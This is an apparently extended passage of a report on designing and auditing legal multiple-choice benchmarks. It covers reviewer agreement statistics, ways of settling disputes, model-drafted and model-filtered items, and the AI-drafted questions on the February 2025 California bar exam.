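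The outside reviewers consider whether the question tests something a new lawyer needs to know, whether the facts are realistic, and whether it contains gender, racial, regional or other bias. A question can fail on any of these points even if its answer key is correct. LexEval's published guidelines mention bias among annotators but don't instruct reviewers to check whether a question matters in practice.

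After this, the examiners test the questions on real candidates. According to The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams*, 25 of the 200 questions on each exam are unscored trials, compared with 10 in the older account. Candidates can't tell which questions don't count, so they have the same reason to try on every question. For the NextGen exam, NCBE (2026) ran four pilots with more than 2,500 final-year law students and recent graduates, followed by a field test with 4,016 participants at 88 law schools. The field test assigned sets of questions to participants at random, so if one question proves harder than another, the difference is unlikely to come from who answered it.

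Trial results can reveal faults that no reviewer noticed. Imagine these results for the chair item, with D as the key:

| Option | Strongest third of candidates | Weakest third of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 25% |
| C | 65% | 25% |
| D (key) | 20% | 30% |

Strong candidates should choose the key more often than weak ones, but here they prefer C. The key is right, although an examiner who saw this pattern would suspect an error. The strong candidates know that a dealer's signed promise is binding but have forgotten the three-month limit. Examiners can use the numbers to find items to recheck, but they can only determine which option is correct by checking the statute.

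Testing items on people would be expensive for a benchmark the size of LexEval. If 50 law students answered each of 4,800 items at 1.8 minutes per item, the average pace of the old bar exam, the trial would take 7,200 hours of student time. A trial of 300 items would take 450 hours, which a well-funded team could manage. This is one reason to prefer a few hundred well-tested items to several thousand that only one or two people have read.

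### Qualifications, specialism and pay

A criminal lawyer who has shown broad knowledge of law by passing a national legal examination may still miss a subtle mistake in an item on inheritance. Li and colleagues report the qualifications of LexEval's experts but not their fields, so readers can't tell whether specialists reviewed the items on their own subjects.

The clearest evidence that a reviewer's specialty matters comes from a science benchmark, GPQA. Skilled people from other fields chose the keyed answer only 34% of the time, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. Experts in the right field scored 65%. Two areas of law probably differ less than chemistry and biology do, and GPQA's questions were written to be too hard for outsiders. Still, a legal reviewer from the wrong field may miss more errors and flag more sound questions as flawed.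 The bar examiners avoid this problem by choosing outside reviewers for each subject, and Yu and colleagues avoided it by restricting MSLR to insider trading.

Reviewers with doctorates and reviewers with practical experience may also catch different faults. A professor is perhaps more likely to know that scholars dispute a rule, and a practitioner is perhaps more likely to know that courts never apply it the way the question assumes. The bar examiners' pairing of the two therefore seems a good choice, though the published accounts don't measure its effect.

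Pay varies widely between projects. LexEval paid its writers $0.70 for an approved question, while CaseGen paid its annotators $10.95 for a court case with about eight pieces of evidence. Shi and colleagues report that each question took an average of three hours and cost over 100 yuan in labour, which is at least about $4.80 an hour at seven yuan to the dollar. A LexEval writer would have had to finish an approved question about every nine minutes to earn as much.

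The stated rate is nine minutes per item. That is plenty for an item on what Article 645 provides, since the writer can copy the options from the civil code, but very little for a judicial analysis based on case facts that average 2,775 characters. Using the same rate for both encourages writers to choose simple rules and reuse the same pattern.

Paying only for approved questions gives writers a reason to avoid mistakes, but speed usually matters more to their income. A writer who takes 5 minutes per question and gets 85% approved earns $7.14 an hour at LexEval's rate. One who takes 15 minutes and gets 98% approved earns $2.74. Reviewers would have to reject about two thirds of the faster writer's questions before the slower one earned more. The 90% threshold in the trial would exclude most writers with an 85% approval rate, but Li and colleagues don't describe a similar threshold for the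 work after the trial.

GPQA's writers earned bonuses when other experts answered their questions correctly and skilled outsiders didn't. These bonuses reward clear questions with correct answer keys. The scheme might suit legal questions too, although the bonus for defeating outsiders could push writers towards obscure rules that fail the "who cares" test. None of the legal benchmark teams varied pay or reviewers' qualifications while keeping the task the same, so their results don't show how much better a $5 question would be than a $0.70 one.

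## What should be done when qualified reviewers disagree?

Two lawyers who answer the same question without seeing the answer key will sometimes choose different options. One of them may have made a mistake, the question may be ambiguous, or the law may be unsettled. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so a benchmark maker has to work out the cause first.

### Mistakes, ambiguous items and unsettled law

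Suppose a reviewer answers C to the chair item because they forgot that a dealer's promise to hold an offer open binds for three months at most. A colleague points to section 2-205, the reviewer accepts the correction, and the item stays unchanged. If the writer had made the same mistake, the benchmark maker would correct the key instead.

Reviewers could disagree about the early draft of the chair item for a different reason. It didn't say whether the seller was a dealer, so two reviewers who pictured different sellers could both apply the law correctly and still choose different answers. The writer has to add the missing fact, and the reviewers should then answer again, because the new wording may have new faults.

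Suppose an item asks whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken lift, in a country where two appeal courts of equal rank have given opposite answers and the supreme court hasn't ruled. Two reviewers can read the facts and the rulings correctly and still disagree. The benchmark maker can drop the item, label it as contested and keep it out of the main score, or rewrite the question. "How would a court in the northern district decide?" may have one right answer, if that district's appeal court has ruled on the point. "What is the current state of the law?" also has one, if the keyed answer is that the appeal courts are divided.

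Asking both reviewers which facts they assumed and which authority they relied on helps identify why they disagree. Different assumptions about the facts suggest that the question is ambiguous. If they assumed the same facts and both have good authority, the law is probably unsettled. If only one reviewer has good authority, the other has probably made a mistake.

Missing context seems to be a common cause of disagreement. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked two experts in human rights law to predict the outcomes of 40 European Court of Human Rights cases and highlight the facts that supported each prediction. Their highlights matched only weakly, mainly because the task left out legal context. For example, the experts knew that an applicant relied on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but not which part of it.

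Better instructions don't always resolve disagreement. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), law students labelled the types of argument in 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. The researchers tried clearer definitions, extra examples and flowcharts, but agreement stayed low for three of the eight types, including arguments from practical consequences. In most disputes there were good reasons for either label, and clear mistakes were rare.

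Both studies involved labelling passages, which leaves more room for judgment than answering a question about a clear statutory rule. So plain mistakes probably cause a larger share of the disputes over multiple-choice items than of those over passage labels.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers each accept or reject the same 100 items:

| | Reviewer 2 accepts | Reviewer 2 rejects |
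|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 accepts | 85 | 6 |
| Reviewer 1 rejects | 4 | 5 |

They agree on 90 items. That sounds good, but two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer accepts items. Reviewer 1 accepts 91% and Reviewer 2 accepts 89%, so the calculation is:

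- Both accept by chance: 0.91 × 0.89 = 0.8099
- Both reject by chance: 0.09 × 0.11 = 0.0099
- Expected agreement: 0.8099 + 0.0099 = 0.8198
- Kappa: (0.90 − 0.8198) ÷ (1 − 0.8198) = 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.45 is mediocre. Of the 15 items that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 5. The review is meant to find bad items, and the reviewers mostly disagreed about which ones were bad. Raw agreement was still 90%, mostly because both accepted the other 85 items. If they had both accepted 45 items, both rejected 45 and disagreed on the other 10, with each rejecting 5, raw agreement would also be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

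In real legal data, raw agreement can be high even when agreement corrected for chance is low. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, had law students label 200 provisions of EU regulations. One label was for rules that give somebody the power to impose duties on others. The three students who used it agreed 89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle more than two annotators, was only 0.25. Such rules were rare, so most of the agreement was about text that obviously didn't contain one.

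In the example, kappa depends heavily on 15 items, so its 95% margin of error is about ±0.33. Kappa also depends on which decision the reviewers are making. If two reviewers choose the same letter on 90 of 100 four-option items, and each uses the four letters equally often, chance agreement is only 25% and kappa is 0.87. It therefore makes sense to publish the full table of votes alongside kappa. Kappa can't show whether the reviewers are right, since two reviewers with the same misconception will agree.

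### What legal datasets report about disagreement

In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) analysed how conflicting labels were handled in legal machine-learning datasets. Every dataset in the analysis had removed all traces of disagreement, and the publications often said little about how the initial labels became the "gold standard". According to van Dijck and colleagues, Braun examined 29 publications, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.76 among those that reported it. That average may overstate agreement in the field, because teams with poor agreement have less reason to publish it.

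Some later projects have been more open, publishing every annotator's labels as well as the final ones. They include the Czech team's project and *Verhältnismäßigkeit*, a dataset of 300 German Constitutional Court decisions.

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) describe reviewer disagreement in unusual detail in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Six people with legal training rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act. Each excerpt was rated by three of the six, who explained each score in writing. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

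Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who tended to give low scores and one who tended to give high scores. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both annotators' scores because they didn't want to exclude people after seeing the results. This seems right, since a strict annotator may be the one who reads the law correctly. It would be better for annotators to discuss a few practice excerpts before the real scoring, so that they have a similar idea of what a 2 or a 4 means.

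The worst split was over a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues compare language models' scores with the median expert score, which here is 5, as it would be if all three experts had been sure that the system complied. A model that gave a low score, as one expert did, would do badly on this excerpt. The individual scores are public, so readers can at least see that the experts disagreed.

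### Ways to settle a dispute

There are five main ways to deal with a dispute:

| Method | Where it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion until everyone agrees | Mistakes and missing facts | The less confident person gives in |
| Majority vote | Independent mistakes | The majority shares a misconception |
| Decision by a senior expert (adjudication) | Disputes that need specialist knowledge | One person's view becomes the key |
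| Removing the item | Items that aren't worth repairing | Sound but difficult items disappear |
| Keeping the spread of answers | Unsettled law | There is no single key to score against |

Reviewers who disagree should first discuss the item, because a reviewer who has missed a rule will usually accept a correction. Discussion can also improve the instructions for later items. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), researchers discussed the US Supreme Court paragraphs that caused the most disagreement and revised their labelling guide as a result. But LexEval requires consensus even when the law is unsettled, so someone has to give way and the item gets a definite answer that it shouldn't have.

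A majority vote is a quicker way to settle a disagreement. If three reviewers are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 94% of the time. However, the answer key doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes stricter versions, such as requiring a supermajority, and mentions the concern that majority voting can drown out valid minority views. This is a particular problem in law because the dissenter on a tax question may be the only tax lawyer in the group.

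Automatically removing disputed items is wasteful. In the earlier example of blind review, it would remove about 143 sound items along with 47 bad ones, and the sound ones would probably be harder than average.

Legal projects often use adjudication, and its results depend a lot on the adjudicator. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, studied 1,015 pairs, each made up of a passage from a French court decision and an article of the Civil Code. Two legally trained annotators judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.33, and a third expert decided the other 339.

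The published totals imply that the third expert rejected around nine in ten disputed pairs, whichever annotator had accepted them. The third expert answered no to 240 of the 256 pairs that only the second annotator had accepted, and to 74 of the 83 that only the first had accepted. That could explain why the third expert sided with the first annotator, who had rejected most of the disputed pairs, in 73.5% of the disputes. The figure doesn't necessarily mean that the first annotator was more reliable. Perhaps nearly all the disputed pairs deserved rejection, or the third expert may have treated a dispute as a reason to say no. In either case, one person's standard determined the answer for a third of the dataset.

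The arbiter in the Czech project assigned one of the labels that the original annotators had proposed. That is reasonable when the categories are fixed, but the adjudicator of a multiple-choice item also needs to be able to send it back for rewriting or declare the legal point unsettled.

### Seniority, group pressure and independent votes

There is some evidence that senior people's views prevail. For *ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset of German statutes, the lead author labelled every text, compared the results with those of other annotators and then settled the remaining disputes. The final labels favoured the lead author in 12.7% of instances and the other annotator in 2.9%. The lead author may have understood the task better, or may have found their own first answers more convincing, as people tend to. These figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. Using an adjudicator who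 has not already given an answer avoids this problem.

Van Dijck and colleagues designed their procedure to reduce group pressure. After the students had labelled the provisions independently, they learned where they disagreed, but not what the others had chosen. In groups of three, they also didn't know who had disagreed with whom. They then reconsidered their labels without consulting each other. Finally, one of the researchers acted as arbiter and corrected what looked like errors. Krippendorff's alpha changed as follows for four of the labels:

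| Label | Independent labels | After reconsidering alone | After the arbiter's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Exception | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Power | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

A second look removed much of the disagreement about prohibitions and exceptions without any discussion, so pressure from colleagues can't explain the improvement. The arbiter was supposed to correct only errors and leave genuine disagreement in place. Van Dijck and colleagues doubt this happened, because final agreement was so high for most labels. They think the arbiter probably applied a personal interpretation of the guidelines.

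The study had no comparison group in which students could see each other's answers, so it doesn't measure how strong group pressure is. Independent votes are still important, because agreement figures are only meaningful if they come from votes cast before any discussion. A team that kept only its final labels could report agreement of 0.98 on prohibitions when the students had started at 0.49.

If reviewers' individual votes aren't recorded, their agreement can't be calculated later. For *MAUD* (2023), a dataset about merger agreements, teams of three law students agreed on each answer, and experienced lawyers reviewed the result. The project took more than 10,000 hours of work, but the records needed to calculate agreement weren't kept. *MAUD* can report only the lawyers' impression that they agreed with the students about 80% of the time.

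Reviewers should record their answers separately whenever they are choosing or approving an answer key, especially when one of them is senior to the others or supervises them. The letter of the chosen answer and a line of reasoning are enough. Each reviewer can then reconsider alone before the group discusses any remaining disagreements, with the most senior person speaking last. If the dispute goes to an adjudicator, it is better to pass on the arguments without the reviewers' names. These steps are unnecessary for spelling or layout, where one person can usually see that another is right.

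### Writing down the reasons

A documented rationale for a disputed item should include the first votes, the arguments, the authority relied on, the final decision, the reason for it and the date. Here is an invented record for the chair item, in which one reviewer chose B, the option that treats a promise of more than three months as void:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| First votes, 2 December 2026 | Reviewer 1: D. Reviewer 2: B. Neither had seen the key. |
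| Argument for D | A longer promise still binds the dealer for the first three months, and the dealer tried to withdraw after two. |
| Argument for B | Section 2-205 doesn't allow an offer to be irrevocable for more than three months, so a promise to keep one open for five doesn't meet its conditions. |
| Authority relied on | Section 2-205, District of Columbia version in force on 1 December 2026, and the official comment |
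| Cause of the dispute | Reviewer 2 had not read the official comment. |
| Final decision, 4 December 2026 | Keep D as the key. Don't change the wording. |
| Reason | The comment deals with promises longer than three months and supports D. |
| Decided by | An adjudicator who had neither written nor reviewed the item |
| Check again if | The section changes, or a court in the District rejects the comment's reading |

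If lawmakers later raised the limit to six months, the benchmark maker could search the records for section 2-205 and find every item that depends on it. In an updated version of this item, the dealer would be bound for the full five months, so the correct answer would change from D to C. Without those records, someone would have to reread the whole benchmark.

The record also makes it easier for outsiders to challenge the key. A lawyer who believes that B is correct can see that the reviewers considered that argument but chose D because of an official comment, which courts usually respect but don't have to follow. The lawyer would therefore need to find a ruling that rejects the comment. Without the record, the lawyer would see only the letter D and couldn't tell whether the benchmark maker had considered B.

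Floro and colleagues published several worked examples of this kind. In one, a French court held that a copy of a credit offer was only "a beginning of proof in writing". The second annotator thought the court had applied Article 1361 of the Civil Code because the same phrase appears there. The first disagreed because consumer credit has its own code with its own rules of proof, and the third expert agreed with the first. Publishing this reasoning lets a specialist in French consumer law who thinks the decision is wrong see which point to dispute.

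Benchmark makers may have good reason to delay publishing such records, because models could later train on the rationales, which reveal the answers. They could still show the records to outside auditors, or release them for items no longer in use.

### Should unsettled questions be removed?

The argument for removing disputed questions is that a multiple-choice question needs an answer key that competent lawyers would accept. If courts are divided on whether a tenant may withhold rent, a key of "yes" rewards a model for agreeing with the benchmark maker and penalises an equally well-supported "no". Such questions make the score harder to interpret, and adding more of them doesn't fix the problem.

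The argument against excluding contested questions is that clients often pay lawyers because the answer is uncertain. A lawyer may have to judge which side is more likely to win, or how to act safely until a higher court decides. A benchmark without contested questions can't test whether a model does this well, or even notices that the law is unsettled. Shi and colleagues make the related complaint that existing legal benchmarks are too standardised to capture the ambiguity of real practice. But their consultation tasks require the model to ask clients for missing facts, which is a different skill from judging uncertain law.

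Removing disputed items can also hide particular kinds of error. Floro and colleagues trained a combination of models to do the same task as their annotators. It wrongly answered "yes" for 66 pairs, and 45 of these were among the third of pairs that the annotators had disputed, so removing the disputed pairs would have hidden most of these errors. But the published totals imply that overall accuracy was no lower on disputed pairs, because nearly all had "no" as the final answer and the combined model answered "no" about two thirds of the time. Removing disputed items therefore won't necessarily raise scores.

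Benchmark makers could also keep the experts' votes instead of a single key. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts judged whether online posts were hate speech that could be prosecuted. A post was labelled prosecutable if all three said yes, "likely" prosecutable if two did, and "unlikely" if one did. Benchmark makers could then compare a model's stated confidence with the share of experts who said yes. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and T.y.s.s. (2024) made a similar comparison with judges' votes and found only limited alignment.

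Three experts are too few to measure how divided a profession is. If two out of three randomly chosen lawyers say yes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all lawyers who would say yes runs from about 9% to 99%. A split among three reviewers is a good reason to recheck the item, but a poor target for scoring a model's confidence.

For most multiple-choice benchmarks, the best compromise is probably to leave unsettled questions out of the main score and publish them separately, with the reviewers' votes and arguments. Some can return to the main test if they are rewritten to ask whether the law is settled, as long as someone regularly checks for new rulings. The benchmark maker should also report how many items were removed from each field. If reviewers removed 5 of 200 items on sales law but 60 of 200 on AI regulation, the two scores would cover very different shares of their fields,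 and a model's 90% on AI regulation would apply only to the more settled part of that field.

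## Can language models write or check the questions?

Lawyers' time is the main cost of the reviews described so far, so some benchmark makers give part of the work to language models. A model can draft thousands of questions quickly, but it can get the law wrong, and a second model that checks the draft may make the same mistake. LegalBench.PT used a model to rewrite old exams, while CrossLex used one to write questions from a prepared table of legal rules.

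### Turning Portuguese exams into items

Canaverde and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer the original Lisbon exam questions in full and grade its own answers against the examiners' solutions. This worked badly, because the solutions were very detailed and had no clear rules for deducting marks. They switched to questions that a program could mark, in five steps:

1. They extracted the text of 341 exams, separated the questions by hand, and sorted them by field with a lawyer's help.
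2. GPT-4o read the exam questions with their solutions and wrote new questions in several formats, including multiple choice, true-or-false and matching.
3. GPT-4o read the same material again, together with its first batch of questions, and wrote more. A limit on the length of its output had often kept it from covering a long solution in one go.
4. A program deleted questions that cited laws by number, along with near-duplicates, which it found by comparing wording and meaning. This cut 10,951 questions to 4,723.
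5. A program shuffled the answer options, because GPT-4o had a strong tendency to make the second option correct. Without shuffling, a model that always chose B would have scored well above chance.

The program in step 4 deleted more than half of the questions but didn't check whether the answer keys were right. Only a lawyer checked the keys, and found 4 wrong in a small sample of 33. GPT-4o made these mistakes even though it had been given the examiners' solutions.

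The lawyer also read 64 questions based on a set of facts and judged that 12 mainly tested reading comprehension. Canaverde and colleagues tried to use GPT-4o to filter out such easy questions, but failed.

Checks of model-written questions often cover only a small sample. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-v3.1 extract 950 questions from British data-protection decisions for *MASLegalBench*, and three people with some legal background checked 30 of them. One evaluator judged all 30 faithful to the original text, while another rejected six. The published average of 92% does not show this disagreement. If the stricter evaluator was right, roughly a fifth of the 950 questions misstate their source.

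### Did GPT-4o have an advantage on its own questions?

GPT-4o wrote the questions in LegalBench.PT and also came first on them, which looks suspicious. Canaverde and colleagues tested for favouritism by repeating the whole process with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in six fields of law. Both models then answered both sets of questions:

| Questions written by | Number of questions | GPT-4o's score | Claude's score |
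|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,335 | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,389 | 84.5% | 86.2% |

Each model led on the questions it wrote, GPT-4o by 0.1 points and Claude by 1.7. The difference between their scores therefore shifted by 1.8 points between the two sets of questions, in the direction that favouritism would produce. If both models benefit equally, each gains about 0.9 points on its own questions.

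Canaverde and colleagues call the difference negligible, and their statistical test found no significant gap between the models on either set. But the test compared only six pairs of field scores, so it could reach the usual 5% threshold only if the same model scored higher in every field. It would probably miss a small bias, which could still determine which model ranks higher because the two are only 0.3 points apart on the full benchmark.

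The experiment also can't show whether language models in general find model-written questions easier than lawyers' questions. Testing this would require lawyers to write a third set of questions from the same exams.

### Building items from a table of rules

Yang and colleagues began CrossLex with the law itself. For each of 55 legal issues, they made a record called a schema. It states the rule in China, California and Germany, the expected outcome under each, and the supporting authority. It also lists facts that can vary, along with the error templates and banned terms. The schemas became questions in four steps:

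1. Each schema produced seven sets of facts. For a minor's online purchase, for example, the variable facts might include the buyer's age. Some sets deliberately lead to different outcomes in different jurisdictions.
2. Qwen-3.6-Plus, a language model, turned the facts into candidate items in three formats. The first asks about one jurisdiction. The second asks for the option that gives the right combination of outcomes for all three. The third asks the model to match each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a list.
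3. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each candidate without seeing the provisional key, and cited their authorities. A candidate passed only if all three gave the same answer and their citations fitted the schema.
4. Two legally trained reviewers independently checked every candidate that passed. They could accept, revise or reject it, and revised items needed validation again.

The drafting model had fewer chances to get the law wrong here than in LegalBench.PT, because the expected outcome came from the schema. The risk is instead that a schema misstates a rule. Each schema supports about 112 of the 6,149 items, so one such error could give dozens of them the wrong answer key, though a lawyer can fix them all at once by correcting the schema.

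### What an agreement filter removes

Step 3 is an agreement filter, which keeps an item only if several models agree on the answer. It removes many bad items, since models tend to disagree when facts are missing or two options are defensible. But models also disagree on sound items that are hard, so the filter removes some of those too.

Suppose three models check 1,000 draft questions, and a filter keeps a question only if all three choose the answer recorded as correct. Each model is right on 98% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three choose the recorded answer on 10% of the faulty questions.

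| Type of draft | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | 700 | 659 |
| Sound and hard | 200 | 43 |
| Faulty | 100 | 10 |

Filtering reduces the share of faulty items from 10% to 1.4%, but it also removes nearly four fifths of the hard items. A fourth model with the same abilities would score about 90% on all the sound drafts and 96% on the sound drafts that remain.

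Real models often make the same mistakes, so more hard items would survive than in this example. But these would be the ones that such models happen to get right, so they would be easy for a similar model.

This is a reason to be cautious about CrossLex's highest scores, such as GPT-5.6's 99.6% on questions about a single jurisdiction (apparently one mistake in 231 items) and 98.1% on combined outcomes. GPT-5.6 is the successor to one of the three checking models. Lawyers could test how much the filter raised its scores by repairing a sample of the rejected drafts and giving them to GPT-5.6. If it scored 99% on those too, the filter would have made little difference.

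Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Most of the models that answered the inheritance question from Taiwan chose the same wrong sum. If three of the models that chose it had done the checking, the filter would have rejected the question with its correct key and passed it with the wrong sum as the key.

### The matching scores

The result was very different in the third format, where GPT-5.6 matched all three jurisdictions to the right conclusions on only 43.7% of items, although these items reportedly passed the same filter. That filter required GPT-5.6's predecessor to agree with two other models on every item, so GPT-5.6 shouldn't fail more than half of them.

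Yang and colleagues conclude that models recognise plausible conclusions but attach them to the wrong legal systems. Their scores for each jurisdiction allow a check on this. GPT-5.6 matched China correctly on 47.6% of items, California on 46.6% and Germany on 50.7%, which adds up to 144.9 correct matches per 100 items. The 43.7 fully correct items account for 131.1 of these. That leaves 13.8 correct matches for the 56.3 failed items, or about 0.2 per item. The same calculation for other models gives:

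| Model | One jurisdiction | Combined outcomes | Matching | Correct matches per failed item, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 0.2 |

A model that confuses German and Californian law should still get China right. Claude, Qwen and GLM fit this pattern, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Random matching would score above 0.2 unless the list of conclusions was very long. GPT-5.6 and Gemini's citation scores also fell sharply on the items they failed. GPT-5.6's citation score on failed items works out at about 5 out of 100, compared with about 48 for Claude.

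Most likely, the scoring program found no usable answer in more than half of these two models' responses, perhaps because the responses were cut short or in the wrong format. If so, the 43.7% score is very weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 understands comparative law. It's also possible that the filter was looser for matching items, or that reviewers changed many answer keys after the models had agreed.

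Reading the raw responses would resolve most of this. If they are mostly blank or malformed, the problem is formatting. If they are complete but wrong, the next things to check are how the three checking models answered the same items, how many items in each format passed each stage, and how many answer keys the reviewers changed.

### Using models to find wrong keys

Benchmark makers can also reverse the filter and keep the questions that models get wrong. For *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected questions from LexEval and other Chinese sources to study errors by legal AI agents. Six models answered each closed question four times, and the researchers kept a question only if all 24 attempts failed. Annotators with legal training then checked the existing answer keys against statutes and other legal sources, corrected errors, and discarded items they couldn't repair.

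The legal check is essential here because the filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 3% of 10,000 questions have wrong keys, and all 24 attempts fail on half of those questions but on only 5% of the rest. The filter then keeps 150 questions with wrong keys and 485 with correct keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 24%.

The same procedure could detect errors in an existing benchmark. In this example, lawyers would read 635 items instead of 10,000 and find half of the wrong answer keys. The most useful figure to publish is the share of flagged items in which experts confirm an error, here 24%. A low share means lawyers spend most of their time on sound but difficult questions. Stronger models should raise this share because they fail fewer sound items. Several of the models Zhou and colleagues used were small.

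Lawyers should also read a random sample of the unflagged items, because a detector will never flag a wrong answer key that matches a mistake common among models. The share of flagged items that lawyers confirm as wrong leaves out these missed errors, so on its own it can make a detector look better than it is.

### The California bar examination of February 2025

The most detailed public record of AI-drafted legal questions comes from the California bar exam. In 2024 the State Bar decided to stop using NCBE's multiple-choice questions, which it couldn't offer remotely. It hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new ones, and added questions from its own exam for first-year law students. In October it noticed that some topics were missing, including much of criminal procedure. Staff asked ACS Ventures, the company that analysed the exam's statistics, to fill the gaps.

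ACS wrote prompts for ChatGPT and edited the results for structure, but did not check their legal accuracy, according to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, filed in April 2025. Panels of mostly law teachers and recently licensed lawyers then reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them.

The State Bar told the court that at least one legal expert had also reviewed every question before the exam. The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) found that this expert's main review left out 23 of the 200 questions. Both accounts can be true only because the expert read all 200 questions twelve days before the exam. He found six with possible legal errors and 60 that needed small corrections, but it was too late to change them.

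About 4,200 people sat the exam. ACS then looked for questions that were too easy or too hard, had options that hardly anyone chose, or had low discrimination. Discrimination measures how much more often strong candidates choose the key than weak ones. If it is negative, weak candidates did better on the question. The table combines the State Bar's results with those in the California State Auditor's *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (2026):

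| Source of the questions | Number | Any performance issue | Negative discrimination | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, edited by ACS | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) | 6 (21%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 9 (8%) | 17 (15%) |
| First-year exam | 54 | 8 (15%) | 2 (4%) | 6 (11%) |

If the source made no difference, there would be about a 2% chance that six or more of the 17 questions with negative discrimination came from ChatGPT. The mix of subjects doesn't seem to explain the gap. Almost half of the ChatGPT questions were on criminal law and procedure, and 4 of those 14 had negative discrimination. None of the 15 questions on that subject from other sources did, going by the totals in the California State Auditor's *Sources of February 2025 Bar Exam Questions, Issues, and Removals From Scoring* (2026). But ChatGPT's questions filled gaps in the subject, so their topics may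 have been harder to write about.

The State Bar reported that the 23 ChatGPT questions it scored had an average discrimination of 0.18, close to the 0.21 for Kaplan's questions. That average leaves out the worst ChatGPT questions, and across all 29 it was about 0.13. Eleven of the 29 had performed well in a trial exam the previous November, which should have made the group look better.

None of the six questions that the expert flagged for possible legal errors came from ChatGPT, so expert review and statistical analysis mostly revealed different faults. ChatGPT's failed questions may have been legally correct but confusing, or the expert, a lone generalist reading 200 questions in seven subjects, may have missed errors in them.

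The California Supreme Court had not known about the AI drafting, according to the ABA Journal's *Some of California's troubled bar exam drafted by non-lawyers with AI help*. In May 2025 the court approved a lower passing score, which the State Bar had requested mainly because of widespread software failures during the exam. The court also said it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions" and ordered a return to NCBE's questions for July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025).

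The California State Auditor criticized staff for not telling the State Bar's leaders about the AI drafting, and criticized ACS's role in drafting questions, running the review panels and then judging how the questions performed. It did not object to AI drafting in itself. The State Bar now requires its board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft exam questions. Its examiners' committee has also approved a plan to recruit three experts for each subject.

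### What can lawyers hand over?

It seems safe to let a language model draft an item if one lawyer has first approved the rule and the intended answer, and another lawyer checks the finished item. Models can also suggest distractors and be the first to answer an item blind. Ordinary programs do well at removing near-duplicates and shuffling options, since neither task needs legal judgment.

The evidence doesn't support relying on models alone for the answer key. GPT-4o got some keys wrong even when it was given the solutions, and models can agree because they share a mistake. Newer models make fewer errors, but a benchmark for the best models needs items that are hard for those models, and their answers are least reliable on such items. A lawyer also has to decide whether a disputed item is faulty, difficult or about unsettled law.

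An agreement filter would be more useful for sorting items than for deleting them. Items on which models agree could get the normal legal review, and the rest could go to a specialist in the field. This would cost more than CrossLex's method, but it would keep hard questions in the benchmark.

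## How often are answer keys wrong, and how much do errors change scores?

Few teams have published audits of finished legal multiple-choice benchmarks, and most of these audits are small.

### What the audits found

The lawyer who read 33 LegalBench.PT items for Canaverde and colleagues found wrong keys in 4 of them, or 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong keys is about 5% to 27%. Across all 4,723 items, that could mean anywhere from about 230 to 1,290 wrong keys. This range assumes a representative sample, but all 33 items came from EU law and civil procedure, two of the benchmark's 31 fields. If an audit of 400 items from all fields also found wrong keys in 12%, the interval would narrow to about 9% to 16%.

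A larger audit covers MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2021 with 57 subjects, three of them legal. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, took 100 random questions from each subject. Fourteen annotators looked for each question's original source, then decided whether the question was clear and the key correct. The legal subjects came out like this:

| Subject | Sound | Several correct options | Wrong key | Unclear question or options |
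|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 82 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
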